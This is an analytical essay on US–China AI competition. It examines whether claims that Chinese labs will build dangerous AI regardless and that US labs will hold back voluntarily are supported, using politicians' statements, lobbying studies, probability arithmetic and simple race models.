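# Claims that Chinese labs will build dangerous AI and claims that US labs will hold back: do they differ in substance?

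## What the two claims say

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and AI systems are gaining some abilities that could cause mass harm, such as advanced hacking, help with biological weapons, and the improvement of AI by AI without human control. People who argue about how the United States should govern these dangerous capabilities rely heavily on two forecasts. The China claim is that Chinese labs (the companies and institutes that train large AI models) will build a given dangerous capability even if US labs hold back. The restraint claim is that US labs will voluntarily slow, withhold or safeguard their own dangerous capabilities. Both claims predict what competing organisations will do, and both depend partly on things that outsiders cannot see. Together they make a case against regulation, because a US law would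 not reduce the danger from abroad and would not be needed to control the danger at home.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made both claims within a few sentences on 15 September 2026. *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he told reporters AI companies "can self-regulate" and added, "If they want to slow it down, they should." But he said Congress could not impose a moratorium, because "then we will lose our edge to China". He had said much the same on television the previous Sunday. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he told CNN the companies can halt their work at any time, and *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports his warning that China "will overlap" the United States if the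 government starts to regulate. Several heads of US labs had just called for slower development. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave them the same answer as Johnson, that the labs should pace themselves and leave the government out of it.

Johnson also told reporters that AI needs independent auditors and more transparency from developers, and that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet in Washington, needed to "make commitments to one another". He probably holds neither claim in its strongest form, since there would be little need for auditors if the companies' word were enough, and a commitment from Xi would achieve little if Chinese labs were certain to press on regardless. Few people hold the strongest forms, which is a reason to ask what the weaker forms are and how much each one supports.

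### Four readings of the China claim

"China will build it anyway" can mean at least four things:

- **Now:** Chinese labs are building the capability already.
- **Some day:** they will build it eventually.
- **Regardless:** they will build it even if US labs hold back.
- **In response:** they will build it because US labs are racing to build it.

Only the "regardless" reading supports the conclusion that American restraint would be futile, and evidence for "now" or "some day" does not establish that reading. For example, proof that a Chinese lab was training a model to find and exploit software flaws on a large scale would establish "now". But it would not show whether the lab would continue if its American competitors stopped, because the proof would come from a time when they had not stopped.

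| Reading | What Chinese labs do if US labs push ahead | What they do if US labs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Build, and have already begun | Left open |
| Some day | Build at some date | Left open |
| Regardless | Build | Build |
| In response | Build | Do not build, or build much later |

The "regardless" and "in response" readings predict the same conduct as long as US labs are pushing ahead. They differ only when US labs hold back (the right-hand column), and they support opposite policies.

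The claim that Chinese labs will build dangerous AI is easiest to accept if it means "some day," since most useful technologies spread. But that reading also gives the least support to the idea that American restraint is futile. If restraint delayed a Chinese hacking system by three years, defenders would have three more years to repair software.

The case for "in response" is about incentives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that refrains from racing to artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work) makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, because racing changes what an opponent thinks it stands to gain. In the paper's payoff matrix, racing is the better choice only if the other side races too, though the paper expresses uncertainty about this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)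 adds that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to try if the story of a race takes hold. International relations scholars call this pattern a security dilemma. The qualification "in public" matters because a government racing in secret might look much the same from outside.

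Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that advocates of an American race more often say that China would race anyway than argue that a crash programme is worth having even if it provokes a Chinese one. Saying that China would race anyway spares them from weighing the provocation. Mateusz also points out that the argument for racing has other premises that usually go unexamined, including that AI can give one superpower a decisive advantage over the other and that the United States could gain that advantage soon enough to justify the investment.

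In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander questions the idea of a decisive advantage. He argues that nobody won the electricity race or the car race in a way that changed the balance of power. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. A country two years behind in AI just has slightly worse AI, as America's rivals had slightly less stealthy planes. Alexander allows one exception, a system that improves itself so fast that a lead of months becomes decisive. Writing before GPT-5 existed, he doubted that the AI methods of the time would produce one, but the exception deserves more weight now that AI writes much of the code at leading labs. Even so, anyone who accepts the "regardless" reading still has to show that arriving second does harm and that building the capability at home would reduce that harm. If a Chinese lab released a model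 that helped amateurs make a pathogen, an American model with the same capability would not undo the release.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading US labs, states the "regardless" reading in pure form in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay from January 2026 on the risks of powerful AI. He writes that if every company in the democratic countries stopped or slowed, whether by agreement or by decree, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". His reasons are the economic and military value of the technology and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a halt. These reasons would apply to any country able to build the technology and are not observations of what Chinese labs plan.

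In his next paragraph, Amodei argues that democracies could deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, slow them for a few years, and use that time to build more carefully. He concludes that a slight moderation of the pace is possible. His earlier sentence is therefore a claim about the will of authoritarian governments and leaves their speed open. A politician who quotes it to show that slowing down is pointless claims more than Amodei does. Near the start of the essay, Amodei also warns that nothing in it "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", which fits poorly with the word "simply" in that sentence. By September, when he called on the labs to slow down, he made the point conditional. He told CBS that the "toughest dilemma" would come if China and other adversaries chose not to slow as well, a remark quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is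 not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

### Three readings of the restraint claim

The restraint claim comes apart in a similar way:

- **Stated restraint:** US labs say that they will hold back.
- **Cheap restraint:** they hold back when it costs them little.
- **Costly restraint:** they hold back when it costs them the lead.

A government that leaves safety to the labs is relying on them to hold back even when it hurts their business. A lab far ahead of its competitors can delay a release by three months and lose almost nothing, and any lab can switch off a feature that few customers pay for. Such acts reduce risk, but they are weak evidence of what the same lab would do with a rival six weeks behind and investors asking questions. In his essay, Amodei is encouraged that some companies have said they will accept meaningful commercial costs to stop their models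 from helping bioterrorists. Even if they keep their word, paying for filters and losing some customers is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up first place.

Johnson's remarks do not quite amount to any of the three. Johnson says that companies can halt at any time, which is a claim about their ability, and that they should slow down if they want to, which is permission. Listeners have to supply the forecast that companies will do it.

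The two claims are also in tension. If Chinese labs would press on regardless, US labs would lose ground during any pause long enough to matter. Chinese labs gain the same months whether Congress ordered the pause or a company chose it. So Johnson can hold both that a moratorium would forfeit the American edge and that voluntary slowing would preserve it only if the voluntary kind is smaller or easier to abandon. It may well be easier to abandon, since a company can resume work in a day when a rival closes in and Congress cannot repeal a law that fast. But a company that resumes work at that point has shown little restraint.

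Amodei's essay contains the same difficulty in a single paragraph. Just before the sentence about authoritarian countries, he writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. This is the same argument from incentives, so anyone who accepts it about China has some reason to doubt that US companies will hold back. Amodei accepts this, since he wants a common legal framework to manage the race between companies inside democracies.

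Chinese commentators make the argument about US labs just as confidently. "No company will actually slow down," the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Qi, adding that they all want others to slow while they keep running. Ma offers a motive, which is that a leader under pressure would like its pursuers to stop, but no evidence about how any lab behaves. American readers who find this argument too hasty have the same reason to doubt that China "would simply keep going," unless they can point to evidence about China that has no equivalent in the US.

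### Five questions for both claims

Asking the same five questions about both claims makes it easier to judge whether such evidence exists. The questions cover what a forecast of this kind needs.

| Question | Put to the China claim | Put to the restraint claim |
|---|---|---|
| Can they? | Do Chinese labs have the chips, money and people to build the capability? | Can US labs stop, alone or together, given their investors and rivals? |
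| Do they mean to? | Do they, or their government, plan to build it? | Do they plan to hold back once they have it within reach? |
| Would they do so whatever the other side does? | Would they build it if US labs held back? | Would they hold back if Chinese labs did not? |
| What would hold them to it? | What would keep them building if it became expensive or risky? | What would keep them from building once restraint became expensive? |
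| Can an outsider check? | Who could see the project, and how soon? | Who could see an unreleased model, and how soon? |

Speakers often move from claims about ability to claims about intention. A Chinese model's high score shows that its makers can build good models, but speakers often infer what those makers want from the character of their government. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for making that inference. It argues that "authoritarian" describes how a state treats its own people, whereas a threat assessment should consider whether the state is aggressive towards others. The distinction is fair, although a government need not be aggressive to want a technology that its rival is building. Intentions also vary within each country. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that private companies lead much of AI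 development and that their motives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered.

As a prediction, the China claim depends less on intention than the restraint claim does. A lab that sets out only to train a better general model may get hacking skill along with coding skill, so the China claim can come true without anyone planning it. For the restraint claim to come true, somebody has to notice the capability and decide to give something up. This difference may not hold once the question is what Chinese labs would do if US labs stopped.

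China is usually considered harder for outsiders to read than the United States. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that policy deliberation in Beijing is opaque, so scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of rules, and the evidence is more circumstantial than in the United States, which has open hearings and comment dockets. That comparison is between governments, but the claim that US labs will hold back depends on what a company's unreleased model can do and what its board would decide with a competitor close behind. Outsiders can't learn either from a congressional hearing, which shows what the company's chief executive is willing to tell senators.

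### Cheap talk and costly signals

Much of the evidence on both sides consists of statements. Economists call a statement cheap talk if its maker loses nothing when it is false. A costly signal is an act whose burden would deter someone who did not mean it. CSET describes credible signals of intent as pledges or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or financial losses if it backed down. For example, a lab could sign a contract to forfeit money if it releases an unaudited model. The loss can also come earlier, as when a lab spends months of computing time on safety tests.

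An expensive signal is informative only if sending it would burden a bluffer more than someone sincere. A company with billions in the bank can fund a safety team whether or not it intends to listen to the team. The signal also has to be relevant to the claim. Buying a great many chips is expensive and shows that a Chinese lab is serious about AI. But the same chips can run ordinary products such as shopping assistants, so the purchase is little evidence about hacking or biology in particular, and even less about what the lab would do during an American pause.

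*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how easily a company can send a signal without performing the act behind it. A safety policy that a company wrote for itself and can rewrite next year is very fakeable. The paper adds that signals change their meaning as incentives build up around them. Once customers and regulators reward safety pledges, every lab will issue one, and the pledges will no longer show which labs are sincere. The paper also notes that a signal can mean different things to different audiences. When the head of a US lab warns that AI is moving too fast, an American senator may hear candour, while Ma hears a front-runner asking its rivals to stop.

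### How likely, and how sure

US intelligence agencies forecast the conduct of secretive rivals as part of their work, and they have a written standard for it, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015). In it, "almost no chance" means 1 to 5 per cent, "very unlikely" 5 to 20, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99.

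Analysts must keep these words separate from their confidence in the estimate, which reflects the number and quality of their sources and the logic connecting those sources to the conclusion. Under the directive, they may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Two people can give the same likelihood with different levels of confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it before may both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, but ten heads in a row should hardly change the first person's estimate and should change the second's quite a lot.

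The National Intelligence University, which trains the agencies' staff, illustrated the rule with two invented countries. It makes sense to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not to say with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade, presumably because poor grounds can't justify an estimate so close to 100 per cent. The university also found that agencies still confuse likelihood and confidence, since both depend on sources, assumptions and gaps.

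The distinction between likelihood and confidence is imperfect, but public debate about AI usually overlooks it. "Would simply keep going" amounts to an "almost certain" judgment, and so does "they can self-regulate" when a speaker offers it as a reason not to legislate. Both therefore need strong grounds. An analyst bound by the directive might write that Chinese labs would likely continue towards a given capability for at least two years after US labs stopped. A separate sentence would then say that confidence in this judgment is low because the evidence comes from a period when US labs had not stopped. The analyst would also be expected to give plausible alternatives, such as the "in response" reading, and indicators, which are observations that would change the judgment.

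### Diagnostic evidence

A good indicator is an observation that is much more likely if a claim is true than if it is false. Evidence of this kind is diagnostic, and a little arithmetic shows why so much of what people cite is not. Take the claim that a certain Chinese lab would build a dangerous capability even if US labs held back, and start at 50 per cent. The lab announces that it seeks AGI. If the claim is true, the chance of such an announcement is perhaps 90 per cent. If the claim is false the chance is still about 80 per cent, because talk of AGI attracts investors and engineers whatever the lab would do in an American pause. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

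0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53.

The announcement has moved the estimate by three points. The figures are invented, but the result depends mainly on their ratio, 0.9 to 0.8, which stays near one whenever the lab would say the same thing either way. The same calculation for other evidence, again with invented figures and a starting estimate of 50 per cent, gives the following results.

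| Observation | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab announces that it seeks AGI | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Chinese lab carries on at its own expense while US labs hold back | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| US lab publishes a promise to pause if its models become dangerous | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| US lab shelves a finished model that would have put it ahead | 30% | 3% | 91% |

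For the two observations about US labs, the claim is that the lab will hold back even if it loses the lead by doing so. A published promise supports this claim as little as the AGI announcement supports the claim about Chinese labs. Even a sincere lab is unlikely to shelve a winning model, since it may never face the choice, but doing so would change the estimate most because an insincere lab would almost never do it. The 3 per cent figure for an insincere lab would need to be justified in any real case, because a lab may also shelve a model that is unreliable or that it lacks the chips to serve. The more plausible such explanations are, the weaker the evidence is.

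Adding more weak evidence helps less than it seems to. Ten independent announcements, each as weak as the one in the example, would raise the estimate from 50 to about 76 per cent. But ten announcements by labs trying to attract the same investors are not independent, and together they may provide little more evidence than one. The same is true of ten safety pledges that companies published when the public and Congress were asking for them. The strongest evidence would be how Chinese labs behave while US labs are holding back, and how a US lab behaves when it has a dangerous capability and a rival close behind.

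## Who argues from Chinese competition, and for what

American companies and officials have used Chinese competition as an argument since at least 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument through advertisements, company papers and congressional testimony, and identifies what each speaker wanted. Much of the article comes from a study its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

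Mark Zuckerberg argued from Chinese competition as early as 2018, when senators questioned him after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data. He warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Defence contractors soon used Chinese competition to argue for military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a Pentagon contract worth $249 million in 2022. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models before release. The site included the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

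The article shows that the argument has been useful to many firms for many purposes. It does not count how often the same firms lobbied without mentioning China, so it cannot show how much of their lobbying depended on the argument.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, draws on official documents, including the advice that AI companies sent the White House in 2025 for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The company said that state laws could undermine national security and proposed a voluntary partnership between government and industry. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but also to improve its own ability to assess powerful AI systems. OpenAI's submission comes close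 to claiming both that Chinese labs will build dangerous AI and that US labs will hold back, and the company stood to gain if officials accepted either claim.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped short passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies serve American values. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism.

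The passages Leach quotes on China are mostly about rules and values. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. He described China as having too many rules, while people who make the race argument say it lets nothing slow its labs down. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party. Dario Amodei of Anthropic came closest to a forecast. Abiri reports that he told the second hearing a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

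The belief that AI is inevitable matters for both claims, because it is the "regardless" reading without a specific country. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, doubted that any pause would happen, because AI was in a gold rush with few law enforcers. Anyone who agrees with Blumenthal has little reason to expect US labs to hold back voluntarily. Leach also notes that industry witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that anything beyond light rules would stall it. Those descriptions are compatible only if the witnesses meant that AI will arrive somewhere in any case and that American rules affect where.

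Leach gives representative examples but no counts, so readers can't tell how common each belief was. The paper says ten of sixteen participants came from industry, but its appendix lists all 21 witnesses and classes eight of them simply as tech industry. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, so witnesses there had little reason to discuss what Chinese labs would build.

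Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further than either of these studies. In a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Such actors include more than companies. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy literature, attributes the cold war framing largely to state actors and policy commentators who see AI's combined civilian and military uses as vital to national security.

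### The same premise, opposite policies

People cite Chinese competition to justify contradictory policies, most plainly on chips. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* recommends a ban on selling advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to any entity based in China. Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published a similar case that computing power is China's main chokepoint and that the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, also wants the United States to win the AI race, but expects that "heavy-handed interventions" to slow China would backfire. Nvidia has called the export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

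People also cite competition with China both for and against regulation. Announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said America would beat China by out-innovating it and should not burden developers with European-style rules. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed that year but Congress did not enact, also cited the race with China. But in 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched a framework for AI legislation and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules itself.

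Each of these policies needs at least one further premise, and that is where most of the disagreement lies.

| Policy | Who has argued for it from Chinese competition | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter federal rules | Ted Cruz | Rules would slow US labs enough to matter |
| A ban on state AI laws | Tech trade groups | Many sets of state rules would slow labs much more than one federal set |
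| More military spending on AI | Scale AI, Palantir | The money would buy a lasting military advantage |
| Stricter chip controls | Anthropic, American Compass | China cannot soon replace the chips |
| Looser chip controls | Nvidia, David Sacks | Controls would push China into making its own |
| More open-source US models | Scott Bessent | Free US models would win users from Chinese ones without helping Chinese labs as much |
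| Federal AI legislation | Chuck Schumer | Well-made rules would cost little speed |

The two sides of the chip dispute define winning differently. For some supporters of strict controls, it means reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Sacks, the former White House AI official, said it means that the world runs on American technology, which would make selling more of it abroad a way to win. Knowing only that Chinese labs will keep building is not enough to choose between these policies.

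Abiri does the same kind of analysis for deregulation alone. The case for giving up safety rules to win the race, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", needs three assumptions:

- A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules cost enough time to matter.
- Arriving first adds more to security than hurried deployment takes away.

Abiri disputes all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites a public leaderboard on which the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. This is good evidence against a lasting lead, but an opponent of a pause would cite the same figure, since a rival so close behind could overtake during one. Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on the cost of rules concerns environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to the cost of delaying a model.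 None of the three assumptions is about what Chinese labs would do if US labs stopped, so even a complete refutation of the Regulation Sacrifice would not refute the China claim.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts the race but still supports safety rules. It argues that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, so some delay would not make it lose.

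If Chinese labs would continue regardless, a long unilateral halt by US labs becomes much harder to defend, whatever one thinks about chips or audits. But that premise does not show that a few weeks of outside testing would forfeit the lead, and lobbyists used it to oppose laws of roughly that kind, such as SB 1047.

### The case for staying ahead

In *AI Race*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Prasad and Welch defend competing more carefully than most politicians do. They were responding to the 2023 open letter that asked all labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. They call a marathon a definite race because it has a finish line and only the final order counts. In an indefinite race, there is no finish line, any lead can be reversed, and the competitors' relative position matters at each moment. Their historical example is the naval race between Britain and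 Germany before the First World War.

They think AI is an indefinite race, and they give two reasons why the United States should not fall behind at any point. The first is economic. Transformative AI could make the gap in national income between the two countries grow exponentially, and large industrial economies tend to win long wars, as the Allies did in the Second World War. The second is that leaders who think their advantage is temporary may decide to fight now rather than later, a pressure the essay calls "temporal claustrophobia". If China caught up during an American pause and Xi Jinping expected the United States to recover, he might think he had only a limited time to attack Taiwan. So a pause could be dangerous even if US firms would still reach transformative AI first.

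This is a serious argument, and a common objection to talk of a race does not answer it. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that AI competition has no finish line, so neither side can win a lasting victory without conquering or disabling the other. Prasad and Welch agree that there is no finish line but draw the opposite conclusion, that a country must constantly maintain its position. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead has some value, but they deny that it is worth more than leads in other industries or that it justifies abandoning the usual cost-benefit analysis.

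Arbel and Tokson's second objection is stronger. Knowledge about AI leaks to competitors, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up its pursuers too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. They attribute those leads to factories, capital and manufacturing know-how, which spread more slowly than ideas in papers and software. If they are right about AI, an American pause would also remove some of what Chinese labs learn from, so those labs might advance more slowly even if they wanted to press on.

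Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race can create one through the security dilemma. The naval example in Prasad and Welch's essay fits that view. In their account, Britain's launch of HMS Dreadnought in 1906 frightened Germany and set off a race to build similar ships. German building after 1906 was therefore partly a response to the British launch, so it is poor evidence of what Germany would have built had Britain held back.

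Prasad and Welch say little about what China would do during a pause. Their evidence mainly concerns China's AI capabilities, including reports that Chinese engineers had surpassed GPT-4, and the consequences if China caught up. They argue that the United States should extend its lead "unless existential safety concerns regarding AI development become overwhelming", a condition that politicians rarely repeat.

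Donald Trump and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the case more bluntly in September 2026. Bessent told an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A few days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Asked about this the next day, Trump said the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He said guardrails were possible but named none, and he blamed the warnings about AI on unidentified "negative forces".

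Both men were talking about the stakes, not forecasting what Chinese labs would do if US labs held back. High stakes make the best case for their position because they reduce the need for certainty. Suppose there is only a one-in-five chance that Chinese labs would keep working through an American halt and overtake US labs. If being overtaken would be as bad as Bessent says, that chance is reason enough to refuse the halt. The same reasoning applies to the restraint claim. If a US model could help someone cause mass deaths, a one-in-five chance that its maker would release it anyway is reason enough for a law. People who accept this argument about China have to explain why they want so much more proof before regulating US labs.

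Bessent's conduct shows that competing with China need not rule out cooperating with it. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that on 15 September he told Congress that Chinese firms were training their models on the outputs of closed American ones, and that the answer included more American models that anyone can download. The next day, *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the US government was open to discussing shared AI risks with China. By November he was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models and report serious incidents to each other. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

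### What a motive proves

Critics of the China argument often point out who profits from it. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, says the idea of an arms race is a critical asset for US AI firms because it wins them government patronage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares tech lobbying with past cases where groups with inside information and a narrow interest in rivalry exaggerated foreign threats.

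A company's warning about China is weaker evidence when the company has billions at stake. Suppose a company fighting a safety bill would warn about China 95 per cent of the time if the warning were sound and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the warning 50 per cent likely to be sound should move only to about 51 per cent on hearing it. The company's motive is therefore a reason to give the warning less weight, but not a reason to think it false.

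Nearly everyone in this debate has a motive that could be held against them, but a motive does not refute a claim. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies have dismissed the lab chiefs' calls for a slowdown as overblown or self-serving. Some Chinese commentators say much the same. The critics have connections of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research organisations that the article credits with shaping Joe Biden's chip controls. Abiri teaches at Peking University. A hostile reader could use either fact to avoid dealing with the evidence.

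Motives can also be hard to read. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay saying that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He profits if people believe him, but his bet on part of his forecast is also some evidence that he means it, though not that he is right about Beijing.

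Specific claims are more useful because people can check them. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The episode is a good reason to ask Altman for evidence if he describes a secret Chinese programme again, but it does not show that no such programme exists in 2026.

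Self-interest is an equally good reason to discount a company's assurances about its own restraint. AI Now Institute points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" and within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. A lab knows its own plans better than DeepSeek's, so its claims about itself could be more reliable. But outsiders have as much trouble checking its plans as DeepSeek's, and a lab that hopes to avoid a law has good reason to sound careful. Both claims that Mike Johnson made in September suit the companies, so a listener who discounts one for that reason should discount the other too.

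Exaggeration by American companies also doesn't show what Chinese labs would do during an American pause. They might build a dangerous hacking system or hold back, whether or not US lobbyists are sincere. Critics who conclude from this exaggeration that China is not racing therefore need evidence from China, not just American filings and transcripts. Transformer offers some Chinese evidence, including planning documents that emphasise the spread of AI through the economy. But that evidence is mainly about whether Beijing is seeking AGI, and a lab can produce a dangerous model without aiming for AGI.

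## What race models show about beliefs in a rival

People often use the China claim as an excuse, saying that if they do not build this, someone else will. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the same excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says, correctly, that somebody else would take the job. If only outcomes matter and the outcome really is the same, refusing seems to achieve nothing. Glover took this argument seriously, but he stressed that such acts usually have side effects, because what one person does influences what others do.

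Other philosophers doubt that identical outcomes would settle the matter. In 1973 Bernard Williams described a similar chemist, George, who knows that a keener colleague will take the job if he refuses. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. If an American and a Chinese lab each released a model that could design pathogens, and each pointed to the other, their excuses might be true without being much of a defence.

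The excuse is strongest when the substitute would do the same harm about as soon, and not because of you. AI fits these conditions less well than Glover's weapons laboratory, which has one vacancy that either the scientist or the substitute will fill. A Chinese lab is already at work whether or not an American lab stops, and if both carry on, criminals will have two dangerous models to steal or misuse. The two models may also arrive at different times, so the strength of the excuse depends partly on how long the gap between them is.

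### A twelve-month pause

Suppose a dangerous capability is six months of normal progress ahead of the leading lab, and a follower is six months behind the leader. If neither pauses, the leader reaches the capability in month 6 and the follower in month 12. If the leader instead pauses immediately for twelve months, it reaches the capability in month 18. The follower takes the first six months to reach the point where the leader stopped, progressing at its normal speed because it can still copy the leader's existing work. It then has six months of normal progress left to make, with no more of the leader's work to copy.

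The follower's independent pace, r, is how fast it advances with no leader to copy, as a share of the leader's normal pace. The follower covers the last stretch in 6/r months, so it arrives in month 6 + 6/r.

| Case | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | Capability first exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| Pause, r = 1 | Month 18 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Pause, r = 0.5 | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 18 |
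| Pause, r = 0.25 | Month 18 | Month 30 | Month 18 |

Whether the China claim is true depends largely on r. If r is 1, the claim is literally true, because the follower arrives in month 12 whether or not the leader pauses. If r is 0.25, the pause also delays the follower, and the leader still arrives first.

The last row has the follower arriving in month 30 on the assumption that it learns nothing from the leader after the pause ends. But the leader would overtake the follower again in month 14. If the follower could then copy the leader with a six-month lag, as before, it would arrive in month 24.

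In this example the follower wins if r is above 0.5. More generally, if the capability is d months away, the gap is g months and the pause lasts P months, the follower wins if r is above d/(d + P − g). A leader that pauses for no longer than the gap can therefore lose first place only if the follower works faster alone than the leader normally does.

Even when r is 1, the pause gives everyone six more months to prepare, because the capability first exists in month 12 instead of month 6. But the leader ends up six months behind instead of six months ahead. Whether the delay is worth this depends on what the capability does and how much harm comes from a rival having it first.

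The follower's pace is also separate from its willingness to race. A follower that also chose to stop would never arrive, however fast it could go, and one that saw a chance to take the lead might spend more and raise its r. Tests of models can estimate the gap, but r is harder to measure because Chinese labs have been able to learn from American models.

### When the rival's choice matters

People who favour racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates this view with payoffs of 3 for each country if neither races, 2 for each if both race, and 4 for a country that races alone, which leaves the other with 0. In such a game, the case for racing doesn't depend on the claim that Chinese labs will build dangerous AI, because racing is the better choice even if China holds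 back.

The paper then lowers the value of racing, because a race makes catastrophe more likely and because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. One country's payoffs become:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

The paper warns against putting much weight on these figures beyond their order. If the rival's choice does not depend on one's own, then under these figures racing is never worse than holding back and is better whenever the rival races, so even a 1 per cent chance that the rival races would favour racing. The case for holding back therefore has to rest on one's own choice influencing the rival's.

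Suppose the rival will certainly race if we do, and there is a chance k that it will race even if we hold back. Suppose also that the outcome is worth 1 to us if both sides race, 3 if both hold back, and 0 if only the rival races. Racing is then worth 1 and holding back is worth 3 × (1 − k), so holding back is better if k is below two-thirds. If being left behind is worth −3 instead of 0, holding back is better only if k is below one-third. People who agree about how likely China is to race can therefore still disagree about whether to race, because they differ on how bad it would be to lose.

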